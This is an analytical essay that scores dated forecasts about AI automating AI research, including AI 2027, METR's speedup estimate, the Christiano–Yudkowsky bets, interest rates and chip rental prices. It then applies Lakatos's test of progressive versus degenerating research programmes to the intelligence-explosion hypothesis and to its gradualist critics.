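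The scenario's figure for how much AI speeds up software research is a better test, because the speedup should stay small if the tool view is right. *AI 2027* did badly on that measure at first. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the team's own estimate put the speedup at only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% grade mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

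### A forecasting model that was too slow

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a mathematical model of when AI would automate AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was then late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), those medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

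New measurements showing that time horizons were doubling faster than the team had assumed explain only part of that shift. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that cut brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision.

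In August, the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simple version, the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speedup of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess over one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028 for the Automated Coder. But the current speedup is unsettled. If it were already 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported in their poll, the same calculation would give September 2027, eight months earlier.

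By then the team thought events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", partly because China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was now speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speedup was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

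If METR is right, the model gave a 4% chance to something that happened three months later, which means it is not reliable. Its error was to forecast too little acceleration, which counts even more against people who expected none. The swing from far behind schedule to five months ahead is also partly due to a change in method. The team estimated the earlier speedup themselves, but derived the later one from METR's tentative guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused much less of it, the model's August forecast may have been reasonable.

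The new dates depend heavily on the same guess. One of the team's methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, and its median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026 makes that date later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it.

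### Promises from company leaders

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That October he said the 90% prediction had come true inside Anthropic. But in May 2026, after both deadlines had passed, the company put AI's share of its merged code at just over 80%. The two figures may measure different things, since people don't merge everything a model writes. The prediction was further off for the software industry as a whole, where AI coding was less common. Whether or not the prediction came true, the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

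OpenAI's main dated goal was more directly related to recursive self-improvement. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements".

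OpenAI set this goal, chose the measurements and graded the result. According to the same announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction, but it shows how undemanding the definition is. OpenAI probably met the goal, but most people who expect a fizzle, or progress driven by compute and data, could also have expected it to do so.

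### Agents in another decade

Sceptics made dated forecasts too. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he wrote that a "powerful alien tool" was transforming his profession (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

Karpathy's decade doesn't end until 2035, and agents still fail at plenty of messy jobs, so the claim could still prove true on a strict reading of "work". The reasons sceptics gave at the time have held up less well. Many argued that agents first needed a new ability, such as continuing to learn on the job. Wiblin could find no progress on any of these abilities before programmers began handing agents whole projects, so at least for coding, lacking them wasn't the obstacle sceptics thought it was.

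That failure is strong evidence against the view that useful agents were many years away, but it is little evidence for an intelligence explosion or against a fizzle. Wiblin's best explanation for the better agents is that developers used more data and compute, and someone who thinks progress depends on those inputs would have predicted the improvement.

Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that models lacked basic abilities to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still thinks this weakness limits what they can do at work, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

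### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the gold medal

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, was for years the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. In 2018 he made this view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought AI could go from modest economic effects to overwhelming power with much less warning. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and world output has been growing at around 3%, so the disagreement is unresolved.

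After debating takeoff speeds in late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave probabilities that an AI system would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of at least two. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to about 50%. That shift corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.3, roughly the same as the factor from comparing their forecasts.

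The result may be even weaker evidence about takeoff than that, because the two forecasts were about how soon AI would be good at competition mathematics, and a gradual process can still reach a milestone early. A year before the gold, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of the gold threshold, though they took far longer than the contest allows. In 2025, neither company's system solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano was wrong about the date, but the scores rose as a gradualist would expect.

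His views have since changed a lot. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. If superintelligence arrived that soon and quickly transformed the economy, world output would have little time to complete a four-year doubling first. His forecast of a gradual takeoff could therefore prove wrong by the terms he set in 2018.

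### Forecasts still open

Other forecasters still disagree enough that the next few years could help show who is right. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, who differ mainly over whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50% and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction testable, starting from Amodei's description of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

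| Due | Forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | "Powerful AI" | Anthropic |
| 2027 | A Superhuman AI Researcher, more likely than not | AI Futures Project |
| By the end of 2027 | AI that can beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed | Erdil |
| November 2027 | Superintelligence, about one chance in three | Christiano |
| From 2027 | Pretraining advances could conceivably come in a rush | OpenAI |
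| March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | OpenAI |
| Before 2029 | An intelligence explosion: about 20% or more than 50% | Erdil; Kokotajlo |
| 2030 | Superintelligence | Patel |
| About 2032 | Near-full automation of AI research | Thomas Kwa's model |
| 2040 | Full automation (median) | Erdil |

An explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by a factor of at least 2.5, and the absence of one would favour Erdil's by at least 1.6. Kwa's date is also useful because his model resembles the AI Futures Project's but is simpler and deliberately cautious. If AI companies still needed most of their researchers in 2030, that would contradict the AI Futures Project's forecast but not Kwa's.

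No outcome could disprove OpenAI's remark about pretraining, because OpenAI claimed only that something "could conceivably" happen. Its goal for March 2028 is more demanding than its intern goal. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, the kind of work on which agents did so badly in the shadow evaluations. An independent panel could use the same kind of test to judge whether OpenAI had met the goal. It would help to agree on the questions, budget and passing score well before March 2028.

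The other forecasts could be hard to score for two reasons. First, nobody can observe whether a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI unless it makes that choice. Second, the AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, and they have already gone slower than that. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after a security incident. Two weeks can't excuse a miss of a year, but a longer pause could let everyone claim they would have been right without it. Forecasters could prevent this by stating now how many months of delay they would allow for a pause of a given length.

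### What interest rates would show

Investors make forecasts too, and they lose money when they are wrong. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out whether markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the standard model

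r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. (This r is unrelated to the returns to research.) If γ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by one point. Fear of extinction also raises the real rate, because people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save.

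The effect is large if investors are certain but small if they merely think an explosion possible. Suppose growth is normally 2% a year but would jump to 20% in five years' time if there were an explosion. With γ equal to 1, the ten-year real rate would rise as follows:

| Chance that investors give to the explosion | Rise in the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 percentage points |
| 20% | 1.3 |
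| 50% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 9 |

The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds stayed close to 2% through 2025, about the same as in the mid-2000s. Investors were probably not confident of explosive growth within a few years, since that would have pushed the yield higher, but they could have given it a 10% chance without noticeably affecting the yield.

A rise would also be hard to interpret. Between late 2021 and late 2023, the same yield rose from about −1% to about 2.5%, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. That rise is as large as the one in the table for a 50% chance of an explosion. Borrowing to build data centres can also push rates up, even if the AI they run turns out to be ordinary. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down.

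Interest rates track consumption across the whole economy, and consumption could lag well behind a software intelligence explosion. Low rates are therefore better evidence against imminent explosive economic growth than against rapid self-improvement inside AI companies.

### What the price of compute would show

The cost of renting chips is more closely tied to AI research. Better algorithms let each chip do more useful work, so companies should be willing to pay more for it. An Nvidia H100 chip rents for around $2 an hour. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests the price could approach a typical white-collar wage of about $50 an hour if AI became as good as a human remote worker and chips stayed scarce.

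However, better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that each job needs. Which effect wins depends on how much more AI work customers buy when it gets cheaper. Let ε be the percentage increase in the amount they buy for each 1% fall in its price, A the efficiency of algorithms and K the stock of chips. If customers' demand for AI work is otherwise unchanged, the price of renting a chip is proportional to

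A^(1−1/ε) × K^(−1/ε)

Faster algorithms raise the price only if ε is above 1. With the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripling each year, the price after a year, as a multiple of the old one, would be:

| ε | Algorithms improve 3-fold | Algorithms improve 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

A 40% rise in price could therefore mean a large acceleration in algorithmic progress or none at all, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

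For years, the cost of a given amount of compute fell by around 30% a year. Todd noted in spring 2026 that it had risen by 30% in four months, and listed a continued rise among the signs of acceleration to watch for. By early July, according to Wiblin, H100 rental prices were up 50% since December and slightly higher than two years before, even though better chips had come out since then.

The timing suggests that customer demand, rather than self-improvement, pushed up chip rents. Rents began to rise when coding agents became useful enough for programmers to rely on them, which increased demand without requiring algorithms to improve faster than before. Supply was also slow to respond, because the number of machines that can print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. Both explanations would hold even if AI were just a very popular tool. A fall in rents would be equally ambiguous,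 since it could mean that algorithms had stalled, factories had caught up, or customers needed fewer chips for the same work.

The price would be more informative alongside figures on who was renting the chips. If AI research had become much more productive, companies should outbid their customers for compute and keep more of it for research, so rents would stay high even as sales growth slowed. In November, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that progress had doubled. Companies may have been diverting chips to research, or customers may have had less use for better models than the benchmarks suggest. Published figures on how companies divide their compute between research and customers would help show which explanation is right.

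## Whether the research programme is progressive or degenerating

A forecaster can miss a date and still be right about how AI works, or get the date right by luck. Lakatos judged a theory by whether people's changes to it led to new discoveries or only explained away failures, so by his standard a single miss matters less and a long run of excuses matters more. He came to accept his colleague Elie Zahar's view that a discovery counts as new only if nobody used it to build the theory. By that rule, a growth model fitted to past benchmark scores gains no support from reproducing them.

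### What supporters keep and what they change

Two claims have survived every version of the intelligence-explosion hypothesis since 1965 and form its hard core. The first is that AI systems can take over AI research, and the second is that the resulting feedback can speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Supporters have changed almost everything else: what kind of AI does the research, how much hardware it needs, when the explosion starts, whether it takes hours or years, and whether it happens in one place.

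Both core claims are about what can happen, so no missed date refutes them, and the protective belt has to supply all the predictions. This isn't unusual, since even Newton's laws don't give the position of Uranus until an astronomer adds the masses and positions of the other planets. But critics have long doubted that the protective belt here supplies any useful predictions. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that some dismissed the claims as empirically unsound, "if not pseudo-scientific."

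Lakatos gave Marxism as an example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had predicted that revolution would come first in the most industrialised countries, and when it came in Russia they explained why after the fact. The question here is whether people who expect an intelligence explosion have done the same.

### One program rewriting itself

Good said little about how his machines would improve one another. According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 filled in some of the details. Both wrote equations in which AI workers speed up the improvement of computer chips, much as AI researchers speed up software progress in today's models.

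By the 2000s, the best-known version was about a "seed AI", a program that a small team would write and that would then rewrite its own code. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the arguments of that period, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was openly raising money in 2006 to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked there, estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996.

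This was a risky version of the hypothesis, and it has done badly. Nobody built a seed AI. The systems that became good at research came from companies with enormous computing clusters, and they improve when their developers train a new model, not by editing themselves.

Another view Yudkowsky held at the time has held up better. In 2001 he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought the trend reflected how fast human engineers could solve a series of problems, so faster engineers should push progress above the line. His prediction was new in Zahar's sense, because human engineers had produced every trend anyone could have used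 to construct it. People who look for breaks in the trends of capability indices today are testing the same idea.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the seed-AI version in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky that fills much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a single AI quickly getting far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a local jump in capability "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades."

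Hanson asked what would convince an investor that a hypothetical company called UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Its staff would use their tools to improve their tools, and would keep the improvements secret until the company could dominate most industries. Hanson argued that bursts of mutual improvement among tools are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

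The nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small team with a few big insights makes little progress.

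Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools helped the team but didn't give its members better brains, and the same is true of every human invention from farming onwards. This reply explained away an awkward case, which is what Lakatos warned about. But it also implied a new prediction, that a loop that improves the researchers themselves should behave differently from any earlier technology, although nobody could check this in 2008.

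Other disagreements in the debate were easier to settle. The retrospective scores them by asking whose readers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
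| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and stored knowledge | Hanson |

The retrospective puts Hanson a little ahead, and perhaps well ahead depending on how one weights the topics. The last three rows matter most here because they bear on whether one project could get far ahead of the others. Hanson had listed shared standards and information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. Nearly all leading models now use the same basic architecture, and the gap between the top companies in 2025 was two months at most.

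None of this tests the hard core, because Hanson also expected machine intelligence to bring extraordinary growth, with the world economy doubling every one to twelve months. The dispute was over whether one AI or the whole economy would take off, and on that question the evidence went against a seed AI taking off alone.

### A request for return curves

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the argument into one that evidence could settle. The central question was how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting each improvement in itself. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The physicists ran the reactor at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. An AI's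 self-improvement could similarly die out, continue steadily or accelerate rapidly, and the difference might look small beforehand.

Yudkowsky asked each side to state its view as a curve relating investment to results, and to say which historical facts would rule out which curves. Computer chess shows why this is better than trading analogies. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, which seems to support a fizzle. But Deep Blue reached a rating of about 2,700 on hardware doing 11.8 billion operations a second, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on hardware doing 2.4 billion, which seems to support an explosion. A good model has to fit both facts, with separate returns for hardware and for algorithms.

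In the paper, Yudkowsky also admits that a superintelligence might find opportunities nobody has thought of, but that no evidence could count against an argument based on this possibility, which would make the argument "insensitive to reality." He intended the case for an explosion to work without assuming such opportunities.

By Lakatos's standard, the 2013 paper promised predictions but had not yet made many. Growth economists later made most of them, using Jones's equation. In their model, rapid self-improvement requires the returns to research, r, to be above 1, and some estimates of r are already below 1. A supporter who accepts that model must therefore accept that an r below 1 would count against rapid self-improvement. The seed-AI version of the hypothesis didn't specify any result that would count against it.

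The models gained this precision by leaving out increases in intelligence. Ord points out that most of them represent AI software as becoming more efficient, so that a company can run more AI researchers, but not as making any of those researchers smarter. He calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". It is arguably a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence, but nobody has properly modelled that part. Confirming that r is above 1 would therefore show only that a company could get a great deal of research done, not that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind", as Good claimed.

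Ord's mathematics also shows that supporters can drop one of their strangest predictions at no cost. In the usual equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. But suppose that software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Then the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, but infinitely many doublings would still take forever, so A never becomes infinite. The predicted date at which A becomes infinite came from the economists' choice of equation. Giving up that date is a harmless change to the programme's protective belt, because nobody had expected to observe an infinite A.

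### Compute, and then whole laboratories

After deep learning took off in 2012, forecasters who expected an intelligence explosion made computing power central to their models. This conceded Hanson's point, so it looks like a rescue of the programme's hard core. The revised models did correctly predict that capabilities would keep improving as training runs grew. But people who studied scaling laws predicted the same thing without believing in an intelligence explosion, so the prediction's success gives the hard core little support.

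The change was more valuable because it made the hypothesis easier to disconfirm. If a program on a desktop computer could rapidly improve itself, no shortage of chips could stop it. Once supporters accepted that AI research needs chips for experiments, a low enough elasticity of substitution between chips and research labour could refute the hypothesis, and critics could try to measure that elasticity.

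In the present version, AI takes over the work of a whole laboratory in stages, starting with engineering. Unlike a seed AI, a laboratory that automates gradually should show a speedup years before it runs without people, and the speedup should grow with each generation of models. *AI 2027* gave figures for this speedup in 2025, when METR's trial was still finding a slowdown. The speedup was far below those figures at first, but METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that it has since appeared.

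That is the best candidate for a new prediction that came true. It was risky when people made it, and there was no data yet to fit it to. But gradualists had been expecting something similar. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over Hanson's side of the argument with a 2018 essay. One of its main claims was that somewhat weaker AI would have large effects before extremely powerful AI arrived. A partial speedup fits that claim at least as well. The two sides have to share the credit, because supporters of an explosion moved much closer to their opponents when they adopted the idea that automation would come in stages.

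### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad argues that supporters never justified the second half of the hard core, the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. This claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. There are also specific reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical resources run short, and large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance.

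Thorstad then reviews the leading arguments on the other side and finds little to outweigh these doubts. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing, whose abilities were not so far above the average person's, could design a computer when the average person could not. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of the field, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably smarter but designed no computers.

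Bostrom's argument was more quantitative. He models AI's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He infers from Moore's law that the difficulty falls as systems get better, because roughly constant effort had kept doubling their capacity. But Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort.

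This is hard to answer as a criticism of what philosophers had written by 2014, but it is a weaker reason to expect a fizzle. Capacity doubled roughly 21 times over that period, while effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so r was around 5 in Thorstad's own example of declining productivity. As with other estimates for chips, r would be lower for labour alone. Thorstad accepts that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, and treats them as one of several reasons for doubt. The chip figures don't bear on the others, such as bottlenecks.

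Whether the gains from computing power look modest depends on the scale used to measure them. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential growth in compute produced linear gains in chess and Go ratings. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means about 100 to 1. Linear gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in odds, so the survey result can't show by itself that intelligence grows slowly.

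Tom Davidson and a co-author wrote a direct reply, which they introduced in a forum post called *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

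Retreating to a weaker claim is a sign of a degenerating programme if people do it only because the stronger claim is hard to defend. It can also be an honest correction. One way to tell is whether the weaker claim is easier to test, as it is here. Nobody can say what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, but METR can check whether a company makes several years' worth of progress in one year.

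Readers of the forum post challenged the assumption that a thousand copies of an AI researcher are worth a thousand researchers. Davidson's co-author defended it by imagining copies of a talented engineer called Ava. Each new Ava would be as good as the first, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for worse and worse candidates. A critic replied that a laboratory full of Avas would be a "groupthink factory", because they would all share the same blind spots. This is partly a disagreement about λ, the exponent for adding researchers. Companies could measure λ by giving the same research problem to ten copies of an agent and then to a thousand.

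### Sixty years of waiting

A blunter criticism is that the intelligence explosion hasn't happened. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counts "exactly zero instances" of sustained self-improvement in the 60 years since Good's paper and concludes that people should become more sceptical.

How much the 60-year wait counts against the hypothesis depends on the version. If a seed AI had a 2% chance of taking off each year, the chance of 60 years without an explosion would be about 30%, so the wait should cut the odds of that version by more than two-thirds. But if an explosion requires AI that can do most AI research, it had almost no chance of starting before 2025, so the wait is almost no evidence against that version.

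El Louadi's charts don't add much to the argument. One shows pretraining loss falling smoothly with no sign of acceleration, but El Louadi calculated the line by feeding the growth of compute into a scaling law, so it would have been smooth whatever happened to the real losses. When OpenAI published its measured losses a year later, they did show a break, though probably for other reasons. Another chart shows yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, but the best models were already close to the maximum score of 100%.

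El Louadi makes a stronger point in noting that people, not models, came up with every major new architecture and training method between 2023 and 2025. Those methods account for much of the progress supporters cite, and in April 2026 Anthropic still credited the advances behind Mythos Preview to its human researchers.

### Moving the definition

Some critics see the repeated redefinition of artificial general intelligence as a sign that the programme is degenerating. For decades, the popular test was Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. When chatbots could pass informal versions but still reasoned and planned badly, researchers proposed graded levels of ability instead. OpenAI defined general intelligence as the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that AI had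 already reached human-level intelligence, on a definition that didn't require agency or autonomy. The critics say that each new definition followed a disappointment and brought the target closer to what existing systems could do, and that none predicted what the next systems would do.

Some of those changes were reasonable. Dropping the imitation game after machines began to pass it made the target harder. More importantly, an intelligence explosion needs AI that is good at AI research, not general intelligence, however defined. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the argument required far less than Good's "ultraintelligent" machine, which would be better than people at everything.

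The criticism does apply to the term "recursive self-improvement". Someone who predicted a runaway loop, saw AI help with some coding, and then announced that recursive self-improvement had arrived would be doing what the critics describe. Researchers can guard against this by setting a threshold before the results come in, as Anthropic did when it wrote a twofold speedup into its safety policy.

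### The same test for the other side

People who expect bottlenecks and gradual change also have a research programme. Its hard core is the claim that technology advances through many separate contributions, at a pace limited by the scarcest one. Its protective belt consists of guesses about which contribution is scarcest.

This programme has had successes. In 2008, Hanson expected AI designs to converge and ideas to spread between projects. This expectation was new at the time, and it came true. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu suggested that experiments, not labour, might limit AI research. OpenAI's later figures on experiments per researcher fit this suggestion, though they also have other explanations.

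Its failures are just as clear. Hanson bet on brain emulations and Cyc, Christiano gave low odds to an AI winning a mathematics gold medal, and many sceptics believed that useful agents would not arrive until some missing ability was developed.

The gradualists' protective belt has also changed repeatedly. The supposed obstacle was common sense, then reasoning, then long tasks, and is now research judgement, experiment compute or slow institutions. Different people raised these at different times, and some of them may well be right. But someone who names a new bottleneck only after AI has got past the last one is explaining away a failure. An appeal to an unidentified bottleneck is as impossible to refute as Yudkowsky's appeal to opportunities nobody has thought of, and should count for as little. Gradualists earn credit when they say in advance which input will run short and how much that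 will slow progress, but few have done this with numbers.

### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected that if a degenerating programme can always recover, scientists would never have to give one up under the standard unless the standard set a time limit, and any limit would be arbitrary. Lakatos thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they kept an honest public record of how it was doing.

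One of Lakatos's favourite cases shows why it is hard to tell whether a programme is degenerating. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all the elements were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5, and for most of a century Prout's followers could only blame impure samples. Then chemists discovered isotopes and found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout had been nearly right, although a fair judge would have called his programme degenerating shortly before that discovery.

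A condition could serve as a test for an intelligence explosion where a date can't. Yudkowsky described one in 2013 when he imagined an AI as good at computer science as John von Neumann, one of the field's founders, but faster and running in many copies. He wrote that if an explosion is possible at all, one would expect this AI to start it, and that a much weaker one would probably be enough. AI may be approaching that level in mathematics, but the agents in the shadow evaluations were nowhere near it in open-ended research. If companies reach that level and progress then slows on a fixed stock of chips, supporters should give up the hard core.

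There may also be no single programme to judge. The people who wanted to build a seed AI and the economists who estimate r share a conclusion but use different methods and mostly different evidence. Someone who traces the idea from Good through Yudkowsky sees a long series of retreats, while someone who starts with Jones's growth model sees a young programme that applied a well-tested equation to a new field. Lakatos's writings do not settle where one programme ends and another begins.

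Lakatos took most of his examples from physics, where a theory's supporters can't make it come true. But OpenAI and Anthropic are spending heavily on automating AI research, partly because people in both companies believe that the feedback will be powerful. When they succeed in automating some of it, that confirms less than it would if nobody had been trying. This problem affects the first half of the hard core much more than the second, because the companies can't make r greater than 1 by believing in it or spending money on it.

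### The case for each verdict

Someone who thinks the programme is degenerating can point out that its supporters first predicted a machine that would far surpass human intelligence, perhaps within hours, and now talk about a company making several years of progress in one. They stopped assuming a small team, a cheap computer and a lone AI only after events contradicted these assumptions, and much of what replaced them came from critics. Estimates of r are so uncertain that almost any rate of progress is compatible with them. The one impressive success rests on METR's interpretation of evidence that the public mostly can't see.

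The case for calling the programme progressive starts with its first core claim, which once seemed unlikely. When Good wrote, no machine could do any AI research, but AI now writes most of the code at the company that METR studied. Supporters predicted a growing speedup when the best available trial was measuring a slowdown, and the speedup seems to have come. They have also replaced vague claims about intelligence with an equation that has a threshold, which shows how they could be wrong, whereas people defending a dead theory tend to make it vaguer.

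The programme was stagnant for decades on its first core claim, that AI can take over AI research, but it has recently become progressive, making new predictions that have at least partly come true. Its second core claim is that the feedback can outpace the difficulty of the work. Growth models have produced new predictions about this, but nobody has yet confirmed one. A single speedup wouldn't be confirmation, because a feedback loop that later fizzled would also begin with one. The bottleneck programme is in a similar position. Its supporters were right about much of how AI developed, but they have not yet identified a bottleneck in advance that then stopped the loop.
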